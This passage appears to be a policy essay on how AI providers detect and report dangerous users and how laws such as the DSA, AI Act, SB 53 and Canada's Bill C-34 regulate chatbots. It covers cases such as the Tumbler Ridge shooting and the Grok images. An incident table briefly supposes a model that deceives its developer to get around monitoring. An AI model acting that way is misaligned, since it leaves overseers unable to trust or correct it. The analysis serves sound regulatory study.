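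Providers have less to report when businesses use their models through an API. If a pupil threatens a classmate in a language school's tutoring app, the provider can alert the school, but it can give the police little beyond the school's address. Some business customers also have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after handling a request. Software can still check each request as it arrives, but a reviewer can't read the conversation later, and the provider can't spot a pattern that develops over weeks.

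### What the published figures show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company publishes its other 2026 figures on its *Trust & transparency* web page. Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025 appear in *Public Data. Public Sources*, No AI Lockout's collection of official statistics on account bans.

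| Measure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's referrals to police over violence | July–September 2026 | More than 200 |
| OpenAI's reports of child sexual abuse material or child endangerment | January–June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Governments' requests to OpenAI for user data | January–June 2026 | 794 |
| Accounts banned by Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| Appeals to Anthropic against bans | July–December 2025 | 52,000 |
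| Successful appeals to Anthropic | July–December 2025 | 1,700 |

With requests for user data, unlike referrals, the authorities approach the company. These requests rose from 309 in the previous six months. OpenAI (2026) states that its policy is to hand over data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It seems to apply the emergency rule strictly, since it disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in the second half of 2025.

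Anthropic's bans more than doubled from the 690,000 that Anthropic (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. The totals alone don't show whether misuse grew, detection improved or Claude had more users. Only about 3% of appeals succeeded, compared with 56% of the challenges to blocked uploads in the French survey. The bans may have been mostly right, since many probably hit spammers and people who open accounts in bulk. But a company that hastily reviews appeals against its own decisions would also report a low success rate.

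### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, an opinion piece by Giansante for a Canadian internet-law clinic, says six of the victims were under 14. The shooter had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT the year before.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's part in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26. OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to close it and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Giansante reports that some employees took the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company to alert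 Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because OpenAI's system for recognizing banned users who return missed a second account. The company discovered that account only after the shooter's name became public.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the software's thresholds.

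Account closure failed because a banned person can easily open another account on a free service. Cox's subscribers were easier to exclude, since Cox supplied the connection to their homes. An AI provider could require identity documents, but hundreds of millions of people would then have to submit them to keep a few from returning. Closure may even have made the shooter harder to watch, because OpenAI's staff knew the first account's history, while the second presumably looked like a new customer's. Closing accounts probably works better against people who need many of them, such as spammers, because replacing each one takes time or money.

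The case did not properly test whether reporting works, because OpenAI did not call the police when it found the conversations. People had read them about eight months before the attack, but under the company's own rule they did not warrant a report. A lower threshold might have saved eight lives, but nobody can be sure, because the police would have received alarming messages without a known plan. When Giansante wrote, the authorities were also still examining the shooter's mental health support and access to guns at home.

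A rule that would have caught an attacker is easy to write after the attack, but it also catches other people.

### Why most alarms are false

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. The provider's software flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Because almost all users are not planning an attack, even that small error rate produces about 100,000 false flags alongside 99 correct ones, so only about one flagged user in a thousand is a planner.

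Human reviewers now read the flagged conversations. The table compares a lenient review, which keeps 90% of the planners and 1% of the false flags, with a strict one, which keeps 60% of the planners and 0.05% of the false flags.

| Stage | Planners flagged | Other people flagged | Planners missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 99 | about 100,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
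| After lenient review | 89 | 1,000 | 11 | 8% |
| After strict review | 59 | 50 | 41 | 54% |

If the provider reports everyone who remains after the lenient review, the police will investigate about 11 people who were not planning anything for each one who was. After the strict review, more than half of the reports are correct, but 41 people who were planning something go unreported. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went unreported under a strict rule of this kind, which required "credible and imminent planning."

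At ten minutes per conversation, reviewing 100,000 flags takes about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten people working for a year, which a large provider can easily afford. The greater burden falls on the police and on the 1,000 people they visit, some of whom will only have been writing crime fiction. Not all of these visits would be wasted, because some of the people may be suicidal or may have made a real threat without a plan. But a police visit can also frighten people away from telling a chatbot, or anyone else, about violent thoughts they would never act on.

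The result depends heavily on how rare planners are. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, the lenient review would leave 891 planners and 1,000 others, so nearly half of the reports would be correct. The 99% detection rate is also generous, because software can't detect a plan that the user never mentions.

OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people and made a little over 200 referrals in three months, so its reviewers presumably discard far more cases than the lenient reviewers in the example, or its software flags far fewer people. Rijo notes the company has not published how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without the outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate how often its referrals are right.

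OpenAI did link to a news report about one referral, which Rijo summarizes. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil had allegedly discussed plans over two months to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police held the man for 54 days. He then went home with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what the man wrote, without ChatGPT's replies.

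If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child. The lawyer still has a point about the missing replies, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested it, or if the user and the chatbot were writing a story together. A report to the police should therefore contain both sides of the conversation.

### Is there a duty to warn?

American law generally does not require people to warn strangers about what a third person plans to do. The best-known exception concerns therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist informed the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and released him. Nobody warned the woman, and the patient killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who recognizes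 such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

A court may soon have to decide whether anything similar applies to AI providers. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI in federal court, claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. The widow has since responded to OpenAI's free-speech defense, but no ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December 2026. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports that a survivor filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more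 than a dozen affiliated companies.

The comparison with therapists is not very close, because a therapist knows the patient in person and is trained to judge threats, while an AI provider has mostly strangers' text. But the provider's argument against having a similar duty weakens once its staff have read a conversation and discussed calling the police. OpenAI could hardly say that it knew nothing about the Tumbler Ridge account, though it can argue that it did not know about the Florida gunman's plans.

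If AI providers had a duty to warn only about dangers they knew of, they would have an incentive to read fewer conversations, which would bring back the moderation dilemma. Extending the duty to dangers they should have known about would remove this incentive, but it would push them to monitor everyone.

Most plaintiffs have so far made other arguments. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. A court can rule on claims like these without deciding whether the company should have called the police.

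### A duty to report without a duty to search

American law already has a reporting rule that avoids part of the dilemma. Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes reports to the police. The section also states that providers do not have to monitor their users or search for the material. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation.

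Congress had a constitutional reason to leave out a duty to search. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, usually by requiring a warrant, but not searches by private companies. If a company scans uploads for its own reasons and finds an illegal picture, prosecutors can normally use it in court. If a statute required the company to scan, a judge might treat the company as an agent of the government and every scan as a search without a warrant. The defense could then ask the judge to exclude the picture, so the requirement might help some offenders go free.

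*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) illustrates the Fourth Amendment risk. AOL's filter matched one of four pictures attached to an email to a known illegal image. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four pictures. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, and that opening the email was a search that went beyond AOL's own. Strong government encouragement can cause the same problem as an order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed, but did not require, private railroads to conduct. A law that protected AI providers from liability only if they searched private conversations might invite a similar challenge.

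Providers search voluntarily. Anthropic uses hash-matching and classifiers to find abuse material that users upload to its own services. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the release of a new detection tool. The 126,597 reports in the table do not represent that many offenders, because OpenAI may report the same user or picture more than once and also counts supplements to earlier reports. The total is still high for a law that doesn't require companies to search, but the law's weakness is that a company that chooses not to search has nothing to report.

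Lawmakers could write the same kind of rule for threats to life, and Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already imposes one on hosts. But such a rule would be harder to apply to conversations than to images. A match with a known abuse image is nearly certain to be correct, and possessing the image is itself a crime. A conversation about a shooting may be fiction, history or anger, and someone has to judge what the user intends. There is also no equivalent of NCMEC for threats made to chatbots, so the police have to sort the reports themselves.

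Such a rule would have to define knowledge carefully. If an automated flag counted as knowledge, the provider in the example would have to send the police about 100,000 names. A better rule would require a report only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and judged the threat credible. The law could also protect providers from lawsuits over good-faith reports, as federal law largely does for reports to NCMEC.

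### Are chatbot conversations private messages?

Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian politicians considered reviving the Online Harms Act, a bill that had died in Parliament the year before, and extending it to chatbots. Geist, in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots*, objected that the politicians now wanted the bill to do what its drafters had deliberately avoided. The bill covered social media, where a harmful post can reach a large audience. It exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimizes children.

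Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, traces these limits to a 2021 government proposal that included proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police. Critics warned that it would lead companies to report lawful speech and watch everyone. The limits resemble the EU's ban on general monitoring, and the government's lawyers later cited them as reasons the bill respected Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Geist argues that a prompt resembles a search query, a text message or an email, so if the law protects those from monitoring, it should protect prompts too. He would start with a law that makes AI companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

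The comparison with email fits users well, since they tell chatbots things they would not post in public. It fits providers less well, because an email company only carries the message, while an AI provider's model reads the prompt and writes the reply. If the reply helps someone plan an attack, the provider has contributed to the plan. That is a good reason to regulate how the model responds, but not necessarily to let strangers read the conversation.

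The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argues that the Act should cover consumer chatbots. It cites Tumbler Ridge and xAI's chatbot Grok, which people used to generate millions of sexualized images of women and children without consent. In both cases an American company made the safety decisions alone, and no Canadian regulator could examine them. The Centre wants companies to assess risks, publish plans for reducing them and meet design standards for children, with independent enforcement.

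The two sides agree more than they seem to. The Centre also warns against starting with a duty to report users, because it would raise privacy and constitutional problems and would not address how companies design their chatbots. Both sides want more transparency. They mainly disagree about whether a law written for social media can regulate chatbots without weakening the protection of private messages.

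Giansante goes further and wants enforceable reporting obligations. She notes that banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report some dangerous patients, whereas AI companies set their own thresholds and face no penalty for getting them wrong. Her criticism of the present arrangement is fair, but the example of banks also shows the danger of over-reporting. A bank that risks a penalty for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer will report whenever it is in doubt, and American financial firms now file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year. The copyright studies found that hosts likewise removed lawful material to be safe. A reporting duty for AI providers should at least punish only systematic failures, as Germany's NetzDG did, and not a single wrong judgment.

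### What Canada's Bill C-34 would require

On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, a bill that covers chatbots. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the bill would apply to services above a user threshold that later regulations will set.

A chatbot company would have to reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content, such as material that incites violence or induces a child to self-harm. It would also have to reduce the risk of harmful behavior, including posing as a human or a licensed professional, encouraging suicide, and using emotional manipulation that leads users to withdraw from other people. The company would have to publish a digital safety plan, assess users' reports of harmful content within 24 hours, and disclose each report and how it responded. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these duties.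 The maximum fine would be 5% of the company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or C$20 million, whichever is greater.

User reports could help with some of these problems. For example, a parent might report a chatbot that posed as a doctor. But user reports would not help in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because someone planning an attack will not report their own conversation.

The bill's emergency measures are more relevant to such a case. Chatbot companies would need protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). A company can respond to a crisis only if it recognizes one, so some automated analysis of private conversations seems unavoidable. But the model could detect that a user is talking about suicide and show a local helpline without anyone at the company seeing the conversation. Letting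 an employee read it is more intrusive, and sending it to the police is more intrusive still.

The House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left in early December and will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Most of the public argument is about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, not chatbots. Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) also criticizes the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. The rules for emergencies, whether Parliament or a regulator writes them, should specify how sure a company must be before it calls the police. Otherwise companies will keep choosing the threshold themselves, and the risk of a large fine will give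 them a new reason to set it low.

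## Could systemic-risk duties work for AI providers?

The European Union has already decided that one chatbot company must assess and reduce risks, while Canada is still debating whether to require this of chatbot companies. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the act's top tier, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

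OpenAI must comply within four months, by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It therefore does not yet owe a risk assessment under the act, and there are no results to judge.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) compares its 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU with Bing's 119 million and Google Search's 364 million. According to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the number had risen to 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026. The companies report these figures themselves, and the Commission does not vouch for their counting methods. But even with a large counting error, ChatGPT would still have exceeded the 45 million threshold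 for designation.

The European Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine under the DSA. A search engine has to cover more or less the whole web, but it may return results "in any format", and Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had already argued that a written answer is one such format. The other category, online platforms, would have been harder to apply, because a platform spreads its users' material to the public and a chatbot usually answers one person in private.

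### Does the designation cover ordinary chat?

Suppose a 15-year-old boy asks ChatGPT which parties are running in an election, and it searches the web for the answer. Systemic-risk duties clearly cover that exchange. Later he writes that he wants to die, and the model replies without searching. It is unclear whether OpenAI has to assess the risks of that second conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a precedent for separating them in Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But Article 34 also requires a company to assess "related systems", and they think chat could be one. Others had doubts before the designation. Barata, a critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT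 Under the DSA*, said that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether it will treat search and conversation as one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

The broad reading makes more sense in practice. The same model writes answers with and without a web search, and a conversation can move from one to the other within a minute. Several of the risks the DSA lists, such as harm to minors and to mental well-being, also seem more likely to come from long personal conversations than from web searches. But OpenAI could argue in court that rules for search engines should not govern a conversation in which nobody searched for anything.

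In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the law professor Marco Bassini says the Commission will be able to require safeguards in the app itself, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. If the designation covers only search, those safeguards might not apply to the boy's second conversation.

Designation also lets vetted researchers request OpenAI's internal data on systemic risks, and lets others collect whatever is publicly accessible. Public data is less useful for studying a chatbot than for studying a social network. Researchers can put their own questions to ChatGPT, but they can't see what it told anyone else, so they will depend on vetted access. That has started badly in Germany, where applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

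### What the AI Act adds

The DSA regulates services that people use, while parts of the EU's AI Act regulate the models those services run on. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A model with few users can therefore come under Article 55, while an app with 30 million users can fall outside both laws' systemic-risk duties if it runs on another company's model.

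| | DSA, top tier | AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What counts as systemic risk | Illegal content and harm to rights, elections, public security, minors or well-being | Large-scale harm that stems from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread through the products built on it |
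| Checks after launch | A yearly assessment, and another before any new feature with a critical impact on risk | Ongoing evaluation and risk reduction |
| Incident reports | No general duty, though hosts must report suspected threats to life | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The duties in Article 55 have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, only since August 2, 2026. The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the Article 55 duties.

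Article 55 is short, and most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a provider an accepted way to show that it complies. The code's Safety and Security chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks.

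After release, a signatory has to keep collecting evidence about whether the model's risks are still acceptable. The code suggests gathering user feedback, providing forms for reporting incidents, offering rewards for finding flaws, watching public forums and malware collections, and analyzing usage logs in ways that protect privacy. A signatory that runs its own app on the model must monitor the model there too. This duty differs from the general monitoring that EU law forbids states to impose on intermediaries, because the signatory looks for patterns in its model's behavior and doesn't have to check every conversation for illegal content.

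### Which incidents must a provider report?

American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

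A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU code's deadlines vary by type of harm and run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The table applies both sets of rules to five invented incidents.

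| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A model acting on its own permanently disables part of a power grid, and 60 people die | 2 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are still in danger |
| Someone steals a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report |
| A chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the user dies | 10 days | Probably no report |
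| An image tool makes sexual pictures of thousands of real people without their consent | 15 days, if the pictures seriously harm people's health or breach laws protecting fundamental rights | No report |
| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but no harm follows | Probably no report | 15 days |

The last row is the only one where California requires a report and Europe probably does not. Reports of that kind of near miss help a regulator because other developers may be about to have the same problem. But SB 53 leaves out the harms that people have sued chatbot companies over, such as a single suicide. A regulator could also learn far more from those cases because there are more of them.

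New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. It sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Within three days, a provider can report that an incident happened but often can't explain why. The EU code therefore calls for a brief first report, updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of its end.

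The public will learn little from these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't tell whether any company has filed one. Secrecy is sensible when a report describes an unfixed flaw. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027, but so few companies train models of this size that a summary without names or details may be little more than a small count of reports. Copyright researchers, by contrast, could read takedown notices in the Lumen archive and find out how many were wrong.

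### The Grok images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company (then called xAI), is available within the social network X and as a separate app. In December 2025 it began letting all users generate and edit images, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as summarized in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users could reply to a woman's photograph on X and ask Grok to undress her, and the result appeared publicly.

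The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between December 29 and January 9. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualized, or 190 a minute, and that 23,000 of those showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so it could be off by some 20% in either direction by chance alone. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The two counts differ partly because the larger one includes men and children. Even the lower count is large for a feature that had been open to everyone for only weeks.

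X first limited the tool to paying users. Virginia says in its lawsuit that this "simply made that generation profitable". On January 14, X restricted edits to pictures of real people, but the standalone app reportedly still undressed them. The company says it tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

The harm in this case was easy to see, although most discussions of monitoring assume otherwise. One group of companies controlled the model, the app and the social network, and anyone with an X account could look at the results. Foreseeing the problem didn't take special expertise either. Before launch, xAI could have asked the tool to undress consenting adults in 500 photographs and counted how often it did. Repeating the test on X and in the standalone app after each fix would have shown that the app still undressed people.

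The DSA already placed a similar duty on X. A designated platform must assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks. On January 26, 2026, the European Commission announced that it would examine whether X had prepared and submitted such an assessment report for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

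X might reply that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle, who studied their legal and technical links, concludes that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed them all. That seems right for the version that posts replies on X, but it is more debatable for the standalone app, which people can use without opening X. The Commission's answer will also matter to OpenAI, because ordinary chat in ChatGPT raises the same question about related systems.

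More than ten months after the case began, Vergnolle still describes it as open, which is normal for DSA investigations. They typically take 18 to 24 months, according to *Searching for Answers*. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) moved faster at the start, opening an investigation on January 12 and keeping it open after X announced a fix. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But most of the images appeared before either regulator had opened a case. The assessment before launch is therefore far more useful than the yearly one for a feature that can do this much damage in eleven days.

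The other laws were of little use. xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code, but the code's four listed risks don't include sexual images, and the Commission could not yet fine model providers in January. California's SB 53 had just taken effect, but it did not apply because nothing in the episode resembled a catastrophe as the law defines it. Virginia and Oregon sued in November under ordinary consumer-protection law. Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. If a jury counted each of several thousand images as one violation, the total would be many times the maximum fine under SB 53.

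### The gap between the model and the app

Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, writing for Verfassungsblog in April, used Grok to illustrate what they think is missing from EU law. The AI Act requires the provider to manage a model's risks before anyone builds it into a product, but some risks come from the product. For a chatbot that might encourage self-harm, the developer can test how the model responds to suicidal messages and train it to respond better. But the app also needs a way to warn the user, stop the conversation or contact emergency services, which the model can't do on its own. Similarly, training can make a model less likely to produce deepfakes, and a filter in the app can catch those it still produces.

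The DSA covers apps, but when they wrote, it applied to generative AI only if the AI was built into a designated platform. The Commission could therefore act against X over Grok's replies, but not necessarily against Grok itself. The standalone Grok app fits their argument closely, since it reportedly kept digitally undressing people after X restricted the feature on its site.

They concede that the gap is only partial. The AI Act defines systemic risk as something that can spread "across the value chain", so a model provider must consider later uses when it tests a model. A diligent provider will anticipate many of those uses, but it can't test an app that another company hasn't designed yet.

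ChatGPT's designation closes the gap only for ChatGPT, and only partly if the chat function turns out to be excluded. A companion chatbot with 5 million lonely users may be more dangerous per user, but it is far below the DSA's threshold. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, the chatbot's maker has no duties under Article 55 either. Lowering the threshold would bring in companies that can't afford to comply, since *Searching for Answers* gives estimates of between $150 million and €260 million a year for a single large platform. A short list of required safeguards for companion apps, such as a tested response to suicidal messages, would cost much less.

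The EU has chosen a third approach for nudification, a ban on AI tools for it, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle wonders whether new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing the old ones. She may be right about X. For nudify apps with a few thousand customers, a ban is more useful than a duty to assess risk, because the product's whole purpose is to produce nudified pictures, which leaves nothing to weigh against the risk.

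### What an API provider cannot see

Model providers also have trouble seeing harm in other companies' apps. Suppose a company uses a large provider's API to build a companion app called Robin. The company gives the model hidden instructions to be affectionate and discourage the user from leaving. A man talks to Robin every night for three months, stops seeing his friends, and kills himself.

The provider may have received every message, but, as with the language school's pupils, it probably can't tell which ones came from the same person. It can't see that the app sends the man a notification whenever he stays away, because that feature doesn't use the model. If Robin's maker routes some messages to a competing provider's cheaper model, each provider sees only part of the conversation. Most importantly, neither provider learns that the man has died, because his messages just stop, as other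 customers' messages do every day.

His family might tell Robin's maker, and a newspaper might report the death months later. Signatories to the code commit to looking for such incidents in police and media reports, social media and research papers, and to giving the businesses that use their models a way to report them. The ten-day deadline starts only when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, so a provider that never asks its customers about incidents will rarely have anything to report. This is a milder version of the dilemma CompuServe and Prodigy faced.

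Robin's maker learns of the death first but has no duty under Article 55 to report it. Lawmakers could require deployers to tell the model provider about deaths and serious injuries within a few days. The provider could then search its records for the app's hidden instructions, test the model with them, and check whether other apps use similar ones. One such report would be more useful than months of automated scanning, because it would connect text in the provider's records to a death or injury.

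Deployers will not like reporting a user's death to a supplier that can cut off their access, and Robin's maker might decide the model had nothing to do with the death. A rule requiring a report whenever the user's relatives or the police suggest the model may have been involved would leave less to the company's judgment.

### Would the audits be any better?

For platforms, the yearly cycle produced many documents and little evidence of safer services. In its preliminary case over scam advertisements, the European Commission alleges that Meta's assessment named the general risk without examining scammers' usual tactics closely enough. A model provider could make the same mistake by writing that its model "may assist cybercrime" without finding out which crimes it helps with or how much.

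Some of these problems should be easier to avoid with models. An evaluator can give two versions of a model the same 1,000 requests and compare the results, even before release, whereas an auditor can't rerun an election on Facebook with a different algorithm. This is a good way to test whether a model will write malware or undress someone in a photograph. It works badly for a case like Robin's, because a test can't reproduce three months of loneliness, and for effects on elections, which are as hard to measure for chatbots as for platforms.

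The other weaknesses would probably recur. Under the code, a provider decides how much risk is acceptable, within limits that the Commission can question. It also chooses its outside evaluators, and can go without them if it shows that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to pass an audit. A company could meet all these requirements and still choose the tests it expects to do well on, much as Temu used general facts about online shopping instead of examining its own marketplace.

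### Evaluators inside the companies

A regulator could also station evaluators inside the largest AI companies year-round, as American bank regulators do with examiners at the biggest banks. At xAI, an evaluator could have asked before launch whether anyone had tested the image tool on photographs of real people, and checked the standalone app after X announced its fix.

One of the main problems with platform audits is that the auditor mostly sees what the company has prepared. Someone who works inside the company for months can also notice that a team dropped an inconvenient test, or that staff are worried about a model whose official report looks fine.

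The right to publish would matter as much as the access. If the company could veto a report, the public would probably never see the most worrying ones. The company would still need a way to keep trade secrets and unfixed flaws out of published reports, and a regulator could settle disputes about what to leave out.

Evaluators would have much less power than bank examiners if they were there only at the AI company's invitation. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank can't dismiss the examiner. An AI company could end a voluntary arrangement or exclude awkward questions from the evaluation. A DSA auditor has a legal right to the company's data and premises, but only writes a yearly opinion.

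Lawmakers could avoid both weaknesses by giving embedded evaluators a legal right to stay and to publish, and by letting a regulator choose them. The evaluators would need to examine apps as well as models, and to work at companies that would never have invited them. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and a company with so few safety staff is unlikely to invite outside evaluators.

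## Who can monitor a model once its weights are public?

An evaluator inside an AI company can study how people use a model while it runs on the company's servers. Once the company publishes the weights, people can run copies that the company can't monitor. Some other companies can still see part of how people use those copies, and a few can stop that use.

Suppose a developer publishes an image model. A stranger uses photographs of a teacher named Clara to train a small add-on for it, and uploads the add-on to a model host. A man in her town downloads both and runs them at home to make nude pictures of her. The developer has no record of the man, his prompts or the pictures.

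| Mechanism | What the developer can still do | Who else could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Argue that the user created the output; Section 230 may not apply, since publishing a file is hardly an online service | Model hosts, for files that others upload |
| Notice | Warn the public and correct the next version | Hosts can delete the file; companies that run the model can filter its output |
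| Account closure | Nothing, because users need no account with the developer | Hosts, against uploaders; companies that run the model, against customers |
| Reporting to authorities | Pass on what outsiders report | Companies that run the model; sites where people post the output |
| Systemic-risk duties | Test before release, then follow public evidence | Large platforms where people share the output |

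### What a developer can do before and after release

The developer has the most influence before release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit prompts and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion with a license, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images, but people who downloaded the model could disable the filter. Versions of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making sexual pictures of real people. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 for that purpose.

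The comparison suggests which safeguards still work after a model's weights are published. Careful selection of the training data changes the model itself, so every copy keeps that safeguard, whereas prompt filters and account suspensions work only while the developer runs the model. However, two models are a small sample, and abusers had little reason to struggle with OpenAI's filters once Stable Diffusion was available.

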